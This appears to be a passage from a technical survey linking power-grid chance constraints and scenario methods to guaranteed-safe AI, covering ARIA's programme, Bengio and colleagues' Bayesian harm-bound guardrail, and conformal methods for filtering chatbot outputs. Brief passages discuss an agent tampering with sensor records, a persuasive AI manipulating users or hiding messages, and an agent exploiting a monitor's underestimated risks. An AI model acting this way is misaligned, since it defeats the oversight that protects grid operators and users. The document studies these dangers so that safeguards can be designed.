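Both rules treat the grid as a single pool, but reserve behind a full power line can't reach customers on the other side. Operators therefore also solve an optimal power flow problem, typically every 15 minutes to an hour, to find the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets forecast demand without overloading a line. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) extended this problem to include wind farms whose output may differ from the forecast.

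Their method chooses a base output p̄ᵢ for each generator and the share αᵢ of any deviation in wind power that it must offset. Its actual output is

pᵢ = p̄ᵢ − αᵢ × (ω₁ + ω₂ + …),

where ωⱼ is the deviation at wind farm j and the shares add up to 1. In a standard linear approximation of the physics, the flow on each line also depends linearly on these deviations. If they are independent and normal, the flow is normal too, and the limit in each direction becomes the familiar cone constraint for normal uncertainty.

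The shares αᵢ determine which lines carry the fluctuations. Suppose a line with 150 MW of spare capacity connects one of two generators to the customers. If that generator covers the whole imbalance in the running example, the line overloads 6.7% of the time. If it covers only 75%, the line overloads 2.3% of the time. The solver chooses the shares and base outputs for all generators together.

Large grids were difficult for the commercial software of the time. On a Polish grid with 2,746 connection points, or buses, one solver ran for nearly an hour without finding a dispatch that met the constraints. Bienstock and colleagues approximated the cones with flat pieces, solved the simpler problem, and added another piece where the solution most violated a cone. Their method took about 30 seconds.

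They then simulated the Polish grid with wind supplying 20% of its power. Under the ordinary method, two lines were overloaded half the time and another a third of the time. The chance-constrained dispatch cut the largest overload probability by a factor of 200 and raised costs by less than 1%. But it could not always avoid the need for new lines. On a heavily loaded 39-bus model of New England, no dispatch could keep every line's overload probability within 2% once wind supplied more than 30% of the power.

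### When the wind is not normal

To test the assumption of a normal distribution, Bienstock and colleagues planned dispatch for the US Pacific Northwest grid with a maximum overload probability of 2.27% on each line, which corresponds to two standard deviations. They then drew 10,000 samples from other distributions. These had the same mean and standard deviation as the assumed one, except for the Cauchy distribution, which has neither, so they matched it at the 95th percentile.

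| Actual distribution of wind deviations | Highest overload probability on any line |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2.27% |
| Logistic | 1.32% |
| Student t, 2.5 degrees of freedom | 1.65% |
| Weibull, shape 4 | 2.16% |
| Cauchy | 2.76% |
| Laplace | 2.97% |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 3.55% |
| Weibull, shape 1.2 | 4.57% |

The worst case is about double the target, well below the 20% that Cantelli's inequality allows at two standard deviations. The logistic result looks too low, since a logistic variable lies more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.6% of the time. The low figure for the t distribution is plausible because a few enormous values account for much of its standard deviation, which makes moderately large values less common than under a normal distribution. Heavy tails can still do harm. At a stricter limit of 0.1%, a line that depends on a single wind farm would overload about 0.5%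 of the time.

A 25% error in the forecast average wind raised the overload probability to as much as 15%, while with a 25% error in the standard deviation it stayed below 6%. Bienstock and colleagues also give a distributionally robust version, in which the means and variances may lie anywhere in a set, and solve it with the same kind of algorithm.

Assuming that wind farms fluctuate independently may be more serious than assuming normality. The paper argues that farms more than 10 km apart fluctuate independently over 15 minutes, because a typical wind of 10 metres per second travels only 9 km in that time. But if the forecast misplaces a weather front, many farms could fall short together. With 18 equal farms, the standard deviation of total wind power would be 4.2 times as large if errors were perfectly correlated as it would be if they were independent.

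### Schedules built from scenarios

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators decide a day ahead which ones to switch on. This is the unit commitment problem. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach*, solved it for a modified 118-bus test grid with 54 generators and five wind farms. Given uncertain demand and wind, the planner chooses which generators to run in each of 24 hours, how much each should produce and how much reserve it should keep. The chance constraint requires supply to cover demand in all 24 hours, even if any one generator fails.

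On/off decisions make the problem non-convex, so the standard scenario theorem does not automatically apply. But the theorem's proof needs convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. In this problem, only the scenario with the largest shortfall in each hour can affect the schedule, so there are at most 24 support constraints, one per hour. The table shows how many fewer scenarios are needed at β = 10⁻⁴ with this limit than with a limit of 75,168, the number of decision variables.

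| Risk level | Scenarios, at most 24 support constraints | Scenarios, counting every variable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 455 | 761,394 |
| 5% | 921 | 1,523,320 |
| 1% | 4,650 | 7,618,678 |

Each scenario is a whole day, so an operator using only historical records would need two and a half years of data for the 5% limit and nearly 13 years for the 1% limit. In Geng and Xie's simulations, adding scenarios raised the cost by 0.96% and reduced the violation rate, measured on 10,000 fresh samples, from 19% to 2%.

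They left out the limits on transmission lines, which were the main concern of Bienstock and colleagues. When they included 186 lines, they found roughly 30 to 50 support constraints but could not prove a maximum number, so their sample sizes no longer carry a guarantee.

A guarantee can require a much larger sacrifice on local networks, where operators often have few measurements. Picallo and Dörfler simulated solar and wind generation on a 123-bus distribution network, where voltages had to stay within 5% of their nominal value with 95% probability. A plan that ignored the uncertainty fed in about 10% to 15% more renewable energy than the scenario plans but repeatedly broke the voltage limits. A controller given the true voltages fed in a similar amount and stayed within the limits. Discarding unnecessary scenarios recovered only 1% to 2%. On this network, better measurements could therefore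 add much more renewable energy than a better scenario method.

All three studies are simulations. The operators' reserve rules use measured imbalances from real grids, but they set the total amount of reserve, not how each generator should respond. Texas's grid operator helped fund Geng and Xie's work, which suggests practical interest, but they describe their paper as only a first step towards a practical framework.

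### ARIA's call for applications

In August 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, began looking for teams to apply guaranteed-safe AI to systems like these. Its £59 million programme planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks and limits what other AI systems do. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), suggested applications in areas including energy, supply chains and clinical trials. The aim was to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI has no economic value beyond that of mainstream AI.

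ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot projects running until March 2026. Two to four teams would then share about £8 million more. ARIA hoped that an operator would be using one of the resulting systems in practice by 2028.

The optimizers described above already have a mathematical model, safety limits and a solver. But engineers write the model by hand, and Bienstock and colleagues restrict each generator to a linear response so that the solver can calculate its effects. ARIA wanted AI and human experts to build and maintain the model together, with machine-learning components to propose policies and generate guarantees that others could verify. It intended the same tools to work in many fields. In energy, the suggested tasks included keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels, and stabilising the grid's phase, which goes beyond balancing power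 flows.

ARIA required each field to already have a predictor or controller for comparison, and wanted the new systems to improve on "existing operations" in both performance and robustness. For electricity, this is too easy a test of whether AI adds anything. Without any machine learning, a project could use the 2012 chance-constrained method to reduce the overloads that occur under ordinary dispatch. Chance-constrained dispatch with the same grid and data would be a better baseline.

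The call also favoured fields that scientists already understand well and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Grids are like this, which makes a trustworthy world model easier to build. For the same reason, success on a grid would be little evidence that the approach works in fields where the science is unsettled.

### SAGEflex and the other pilots

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one of the pilots, a plan to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. Together these devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations, but the group considers it infeasible for a central computer to communicate with all of them and calculate their actions.

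It proposes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act in ways that work well together. The learned controllers may perform well in simulation, but nobody has a bound on how often they will overload a cable or break a voltage limit. PSAL Oxford writes that the lack of such a guarantee prevents grid operators and companies from adopting them. The project set out to create test problems of increasing difficulty and a software platform for training and comparing controllers, then connect the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper.

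The project lists two papers from 2026. One presents a learning method for coordinating large numbers of devices while allowing for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to control the power consumption of AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford does not claim a formal safety guarantee for either, so such a guarantee still appears to be missing.

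ARIA also reports progress from SAILS, a pilot on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising applications. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful preparation, but it does not yet show whether a guarantee improves the supply of medicines.

### The turn to tooling and cybersecurity

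ARIA changed the programme before any pilot could reach the second phase. It cancelled its plan to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine-learning components, and from late 2025 it concentrated on the tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI was advancing so quickly that improving these tools would achieve more than building specialised AI systems to use them.

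ARIA then shifted the applications work towards cybersecurity. It had originally planned to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than giving people access to a general-purpose chat system. The plan relied partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says recent progress has proved false. ARIA now considers the need for guaranteed tools most urgent in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them.

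The 2024 call excluded verified software because ARIA thought the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. The change therefore gives up part of the original test, which was to show that guarantees could have economic value in physical systems where AI developers had not yet achieved this.

ARIA dropped the planned second call for physical applications, which would have funded working prototypes and then deployable products. It does not cite poor results from the grid projects as a reason. It let all the pilots run to their planned end, said it might extend a few exceptional ones, and still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among possible demonstrations. But SAGEflex or another team would now need an extension or outside funding to test whether a learned controller with a gatekeeper can outperform chance-constrained dispatch on the same grid.

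## How guaranteed-safe AI bounds the probability of harm

Before a learned controller acts on the electricity grid, a gatekeeper would have to calculate how likely the action is to cause a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues define in general terms what such a calculation needs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives one bound on the probability of harm in full and tests it in a small simulation.

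### The formal definition

The definition starts with a policy π, a rule that gives a probability for each possible action after any history of observations and actions. Three other objects produce the guarantee:

- The world model m returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, for each state of the world and each action.
- The safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model.
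- The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of possible values, such as an interval.

The world model is a function m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)), where S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) is the set of subsets of X. An AI system is guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within some permissible set.

The two-state grid model with uncertain blackout probabilities fits this definition. For a strained grid and a quick repair, m returns every distribution with a blackout probability between 1% and 3%. If ψ is the worst-case probability of a blackout within 24 hours, the verifier computes 6.0% for the operator's policy. An operator who accepts a probability up to ε = 10% would call the policy guaranteed safe.

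The formal definition allows ψ to average over the set of distributions instead of taking the worst case, and it sets no accuracy requirement for the verifier's estimate. The paper's main text is stricter, requiring the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate the range of possible effects. The paper also says that society should ideally choose the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

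### What a verifier can establish

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, according to the strength of the guarantee.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which are improvised at Level 1, standardised at Level 2 and randomly varied at Level 3 |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, using the system's internal states at Level 5 |
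| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every input, starting with the most worrying ones at Level 7 |
| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) treats Levels 8 to 10 as necessary for strong guarantees. Suppose a policy causes a blackout on one simulated day in 100,000. A verifier that simulates 10,000 days has a 90% chance of finding no blackout, in which case it estimates the risk as zero. At Level 6, the estimate converges to the right answer if the simulation runs long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, accepts that an asymptotic guarantee doesn't justify trust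 in any particular estimate, because the sampling may have missed a whole group of outcomes.

A finite-time bound removes this uncertainty. After 10,000 independent simulated days without a blackout, the operator can be 99% confident that the model's daily risk is below 0.046%. This is roughly what Level 8 requires. The 6.0% bound in the two-state grid belongs at Level 9 because the calculation covers every distribution in the set without sampling.

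Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people can trust a very long proof if they understand the checker. But even at Level 10, the proof only concerns the world model. If the quick repair really causes a blackout 5% of the time, the 6.0% bound may be false even though every step of the calculation is correct.

### A harm bound from independent data

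Bengio and colleagues begin with a list of theories, each of which is a complete world model. One is true, but nobody knows which. Every theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability according to how well the theory predicts the data. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action.

If one of several theories is correct but we don't know which, the average of their harm estimates can be too low, because the correct theory may be outweighed by others with lower estimates. The highest estimate can't be too low, but it may come from a theory that the data have almost ruled out. The problem is therefore to decide which theories are still plausible enough to consider.

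For i.i.d. observations, the bound on harm comes from a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. After some finite number of observations, this theory never gives a lower harm probability than the true one. This is because the true theory has the highest posterior probability once there is enough data, so another theory can have a larger product only if it gives a higher harm probability.

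Before that point, the rule can fail. Suppose theory A has a posterior of 90% and a harm probability of 1%, while theory B has a posterior of 10% and a harm probability of 5%. The products are 0.9% and 0.5%, so the rule selects A and gives a risk of 1%. If B is true, the risk is 5%, five times as high.

The larger the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true theory and its rivals, the faster the true theory becomes the most probable. Suppose the operator is comparing the usual normal distribution of imbalances with one shifted by 45 MW, which gives a divergence of 0.1. If she initially considers the true one 1,000 times less likely than the other, it takes about 70 independent hours of data on average to become equally likely. But since she doesn't know which theory is true, she can't tell when the true one has caught up. A Level 6 verifier has the same weakness, except that it depends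 on computing time instead of data.

### A bound that holds at every step

The i.i.d. assumption is unrealistic for an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove another bound that doesn't need this assumption and holds from the first observation onwards.

Let w_t be the posterior probability of the true theory after t observations. Bayes' rule gives

1/w_{t+1} = (1/w_t) × q(z)/q*(z),

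where q*(z) is the probability of the new observation z under the true theory and q(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Observations really occur with probability q*(z), so the average of q(z)/q*(z) is the sum of q(z) over the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. The quantity 1/w_t therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

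By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale such as 1/w_t has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that price and expect a profit. In general, with probability at least 1 − β, the posterior of the true theory never falls below β times its prior. The argument resembles the one for stochastic barrier functions, but here the expected value of 1/w_t doesn't rise at all, so the bound holds over any number of steps.

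The guardrail uses this fact to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. If the true theory has prior probability p and α is less than βp, then

P(true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability in the set, at every step and for every action) ≥ 1 − β.

Bengio and colleagues use δ for the confidence parameter, written β here, and C for the risk level, written ε here. The guardrail blocks an action if its probability of harm exceeds ε under any theory in the set.

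Suppose a controller proposes to switch off a power line for maintenance. There are four theories of the grid, each with a prior probability of 25%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the total down to this row | Probability of a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 2% |
| C | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 40% |

At β = 5%, α must be below 1.25%. If α is just below that limit, the guardrail drops theory D and the bound is 8%, so an operator with ε = 10% allows the action. At β = 1%, α must be below 0.25%, so theory D stays in the set, the bound is 40% and the guardrail refuses the action. A simple average over the theories gives 1.9%, whichever β the operator chooses.

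The bound holds at all steps simultaneously, so β counts only once, however often the guardrail updates the posterior. The risk still accumulates across actions. At a risk level of 10% per action, the chance of harm within 25 actions is 93%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game where an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten slot-machine arms. Each arm has ten known features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends.

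The threshold is the expected average reward of the best arm, so an arm with that average explodes half of the time. Harm is therefore a direct result of success, which the researchers compare to a situation where a user's pursuit of profit conflicts with safety.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. For β = 0.05, α must therefore be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. A theory then stays in the set until the data are roughly 20 times less probable under it than they are on average across the theories.

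They compared this guardrail with one based on the i.i.d. theorem, one that averages harm over all the theories, and one that is given the true theory. They ran 10,000 episodes at several risk levels. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the guardrail that averages harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. guardrail was about as cautious as this one with a small α, although the theorem's assumptions didn't hold in this game.

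The guardrail starts refusing arms before the agent has learned anything, when every theory is still in the set, including the one in which all ten features add to the reward. The threshold is about 4.1, so at ε = 10% the guardrail only allows arms with at most two features. In 57% of episodes, no such arm exists, so the episode ends before the agent acts.

Larger values of α allow more actions but give a much weaker guarantee, or none. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or less once α reaches about 0.001. An α of 0.1 would be about 2,000 times too large for β = 0.05. In practice, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem requires. But at large values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding, and its good overall record came from the safer arms.

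The experiment also favours the simple average. The simulation draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the averaged harm probabilities are correct on average. Taking the maximum should help most when the prior is a poor guide to the truth, which the experiment doesn't test.

### When the true theory is missing

Both theorems assume realizability, which here means that the true theory is among those considered and has a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when this assumption fails. A coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other and never converges.

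Suppose the coin is fair and tails causes harm, so the true harm probability is 50%. With equal priors and β = 5%, the 40%-heads theory leaves the set once heads are ahead by ten. The bound then falls to 40%, below the true probability. A fair coin is certain to reach that lead at some point, so the bound eventually fails with probability 100% instead of 5%.

A critical note on the theorem, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the realizability assumption makes the guarantee circular. Checking this assumption requires showing that the list contains an adequate model of everything relevant to harm, which in an open-ended setting is much the same as the original safety problem. According to the note, the guarantee also has no approximate fallback when the assumption fails.

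There is, however, a limited fallback. Suppose one theory gives the right harm probabilities, and no observation is more than 1.01 times as likely in reality as under that theory. With β = 1% and α set using that theory's prior, the chance of dropping the theory within 100 observations is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ × 1%, or 2.7%. This limit passes 100% after about 460 observations, so it is little help to a system that runs for years.

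The circularity objection seems right for open-ended settings, and less serious where engineers can defend a list of theories on independent grounds. Even then, the proofs require the list to be countable and the exact truth to have positive prior probability. If the mean imbalance could be any real number, a smooth prior gives every value a probability of zero. The operator could restrict the list to whole megawatts, but the true mean would almost certainly lie between two of them.

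### From the theorem to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, the first of which is excessive caution. A theory leaves the set only if it predicts the recorded data badly. A theory that is right about every action the agent has tried, but predicts disaster for an untried one, will stay in the set however much data the agent collects. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which could give the agent evidence about actions it is not allowed to try itself.

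The same persistence can be useful when an agent might tamper with the records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so both will very probably stay in the set if α is small enough. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeded, the false records would count as evidence against that theory and might remove it from the set.

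Several of the other problems are computational. Exact posteriors are intractable for realistic theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate them. The guardrail must also find the most cautious plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action. Because a full theory of the world would be too large to work with, they hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong.

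Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a summary of the work, that the approximation can converge to the exact posterior with more computing power, without unlimited data. More powerful computers could therefore make the guardrail safer. But such an estimate is again a Level 6 guarantee. For the bandit at β = 0.05, the network would have to tell whether a theory's posterior is above or below about 0.005%, and an error larger than that could remove the true theory from the set.

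Researchers still need to find ways to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability, and to correct for the network's errors. These errors matter more than ordinary noise would, because the agent proposing the actions might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Until researchers can bound the errors, the theorem seems most useful as a design for a guardrail, because it doesn't yet provide a number that an operator could rely on.

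### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Critics also doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter most involve people and biology. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

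Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects exactly would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google took several years to map about one millionth of a human brain.

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs only a sound overapproximation, a model that may be vague but is never wrong. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the temperature. For a virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but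 it doesn't require simulating a whole body.

This answers the demand for exact simulation, but it doesn't show that the vague model is true. Dickson mentions that someone could also insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, and a test for cell entry would miss that. Even the narrower test may be very difficult. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says one biological proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

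One of the three replies Dalrymple and colleagues offer is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. For example, it can assign a small probability ε to being wrong at each step, and this accumulates like any other risk. This is correct, but someone has to justify the value of ε. UBS's risk controllers, for example, would have chosen a very small one for their AAA-rated securities.

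They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so adequate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan the system might try. People might also be unable to read or check the attacker's model.

Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine and challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

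Ammann adds a safeguard for when the model's assumptions are false. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they differ. The advanced controller then only has to keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover, and the verifier may need to check just two steps ahead. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods well. The safeguard works for dangers that build up visibly, but not for harm that is already irreversible when the monitor detects it.

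People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them. One reader asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A set wide enough to include every way a persuasive AI system might influence someone could easily be too wide for the verifier to prove anything useful.

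Part of Ammann's solution is to limit what the system can communicate. If a verifier proves that an answer is correct and that no other answer would be, the system can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This leaves it almost no room to hide a message or manipulate the reader. But many practical problems have more than one acceptable answer. If 16 generation schedules meet the specification, the choice among them can carry about four bits. In such cases, Ammann would accept a limit on the amount of information instead of a proof of uniqueness.

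Ammann agrees with Dickson that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, and recommends it for fields with a solid scientific basis and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They disagree about whether AI will extend that range in time. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but considers modelling and specification harder, and doubts that AI will help enough with them before it becomes dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of world models and find counterexamples, while human experts keep the models readable and check them. Such an assistant could help write a grid model much faster, but the experts would still need evidence from the grid itself that the model left out nothing important.

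## Chance constraints and sampling bounds applied to AI systems

Some researchers apply the older methods to AI systems without building a world model. They treat the system as a black box, collect labelled examples of its behaviour, and use them to bound how often it will make an error or cause harm. The usefulness of the bound depends on the quality of the labels and of the definition of harm used to assign them.

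### Conformal prediction

Suppose a neural network forecasts the grid's imbalance one hour ahead, and the operator wants enough reserve to cover its errors. Conformal prediction sets the margin from calibration data, which are past cases not used to train the network. Each case gets a score for its forecast error, here the actual imbalance minus the forecast. The operator sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (1 − ε)(N + 1), rounded up, as the margin.

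With 99 calibration hours and ε = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which is the fifth largest. If that score is 62 MW and the network forecasts an imbalance of 80 MW, she holds 142 MW.

The coverage guarantee is that the next hour's error exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. It requires the next hour and the other 99 to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as is always true of i.i.d. hours. All orderings of the 100 errors are then equally likely, so the next error has a 5% chance of being among the five largest, and it can exceed the threshold only if it is. The guarantee holds for any network, since a bad one produces a larger threshold.

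This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. For the set she has, there is a 44% chance that the true violation probability exceeds 5%. To reduce this chance, β, to at most 1%, she has to use the largest of the 99 errors instead of the fifth largest. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, calls this stronger claim a calibration-conditional certificate. A developer who reports "95% coverage" from conformal prediction usually means only the average.

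### The link with the scenario approach

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that the conformal threshold solves a scenario problem with one variable. The planner discards the r largest scores (r = 4 in the example) and finds the smallest threshold that covers the rest. The scenario theorem gives both results above, the average violation probability of (r + 1)/(N + 1) = 5% and the 44% chance of exceeding it. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) also writes conformal prediction as a scenario problem whose only variable is the threshold.

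The proof also lets operators set a threshold with less data. O'Sullivan and colleagues quote a rule from the conformal literature that obtains confidence 1 − β by raising the target quantile by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). With 99 hours and β = 1%, this raises a 95% target by 15 percentage points to 110%, so no threshold qualifies. The rule needs about 960 hours to produce a threshold, while the exact binomial formula from scenario theory needs 90.

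In the other direction, O'Sullivan and colleagues use conformal prediction to derive the average violation probability of scenario problems without discarding. Calafiore extends this to problems with discarded scenarios. Suppose the planner adds the next scenario to her sample and solves the problem again. If the new scenario is neither discarded nor needed to determine the decision, the decision stays the same and satisfies the new scenario's constraints. So the original decision can violate those constraints only if the new scenario is one of the r discarded scenarios or one of the at most k that determine the decision. All N + 1 scenarios are equally likely to be the new one, so the average violation probability is at most (r + k)/(N + 1). With 999 scenarios, 40 of them discarded, and ten zones (k = 10), this bound is 5%.

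Calafiore says this result is useful mainly for interpretation, since scenario theory already had stronger bounds. For AI developers, the link means that conformal prediction has the same strengths and weaknesses as the scenario approach, including the need for far more data at small risk levels.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction treats all errors above the threshold alike. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a loss between 0 and 1, provided that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Suppose a company filters a chatbot's answers to remove dangerous instructions, and the loss L is the share of dangerous sentences in an answer that the filter misses. The company chooses the least strict setting for which

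(L₁ + … + L_N + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 counts the next answer as if the filter missed everything in it. With 99 labelled answers and ε = 5%, the losses can add up to at most 4. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the filter can fail on at most four of the 99 answers, which is the same limit as in conformal prediction.

The result limits the expected loss on the next answer to 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets, so it also has no β. An average loss of 5% could mean that the filter misses one in 20 dangerous sentences in every answer, or all the dangerous sentences in one answer out of 20.

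In the forecasting example a meter supplies the labels, but for the filter the company has to define "dangerous" and pay people to mark the sentences. The guarantee covers only what those people would mark. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of dangerous instruction, the company can meet its 5% limit while the filter lets every instruction of that kind through.

### Harmful outputs as a chance constraint

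*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts a chance constraint on each action an AI system takes. In its text experiment, a language model writes 16 answers and a smaller model, the safety classifier, marks each as harmful or harmless. The framework estimates the probability that an answer is harmful given its mark, and rejects the answer if this probability exceeds the allowed limit ε. If it rejects all 16, the system gives a default refusal, which the paper assumes is safe.

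The estimate uses Bayes' rule. Labelled examples show how often the classifier passes harmful and harmless answers, and the user supplies a prior, the share of answers that are harmful before any filtering. Suppose the classifier passes 1% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones. If 10% of answers are harmful, the probability that a passed answer is harmful is

(0.1 × 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.12%.

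If half of all answers are harmful, it is 1.1%. At ε = 1%, the system would accept the answer in the first case and reject it in the second. The decision therefore depends heavily on the prior, which is most likely to be wrong when many users start deliberately asking for harmful content.

The framework uses the same labelled examples to train the classifier and to evaluate it, which would normally make the classifier look better than it is. Kim and colleagues correct for this with a safety margin ξ. They count a harmful example as passed if changing the classifier's numerical output by up to ξ could make it pass. They count a harmless example as passed only if no such change would make it fail. They prove that the resulting estimate is never below the true probability of harm, given the right prior and two main conditions:

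- The labelled data are "ζ-informative". If we draw a ball of radius ζ around each of the n examples of one kind, any k of these balls together contain at least a share k/n of the true distribution of such cases.
- Changing an input by less than ζ changes the classifier's output by at most ξ.

The theorem has no β because it assumes the data are representative, whereas the scenario approach bounds the chance that they are not. Nobody can check this assumption without knowing the true distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a large enough random sample will satisfy it for any ζ, but the sample may have to be enormous. Their bound on the data needed to keep both kinds of classification error below α grows as α^(−2n), where n is now the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving α multiplies this bound by about a million. They acknowledge that the ξ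 in their experiments may be smaller than the theorem requires, so the experiments support the method more than the guarantee.

The main experiment uses a simulated robot that must reach a goal without entering hazard zones. The simulator supplied millions of examples, with an action labelled unsafe if it led to a collision within the next 60 actions. At very low thresholds, the robot collided three times in 10 million actions, while a standard method for safe reinforcement learning had 1,000 to 3,000 collisions at the same level of performance.

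This is a large improvement, but three collisions don't put the system far below its limit. Under the paper's definition, each collision can make 60 earlier actions count as unsafe, so there may have been 180 unsafe actions, or 0.0018% of the total, compared with the experiment's lowest threshold of 0.001%.

For text, the researchers used a small language model from 2022 and a threshold of 0.1%. The framework did better than the unfiltered model and kept violations below the chosen thresholds. It also outperformed one simpler filter that rejects answers a classifier marks as harmful, but was only competitive with another filter of this kind.

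A third model, trained earlier to score how harmful a text is, supplied the labels. The chance constraint therefore limits how often that model would label an answer harmful. If 10% of answers are harmful and the labelling model misses one in 20 of them, then 0.5% of all answers are harmful but labelled harmless. That is five times the 0.1% threshold, and the framework cannot detect it. In a third experiment, on production planning, the definition of unsafe was much easier to defend. A plan was unsafe if it scheduled production when demand turned out to be too low, and sales history supplied the labels.

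### Security policies and correlated detectors

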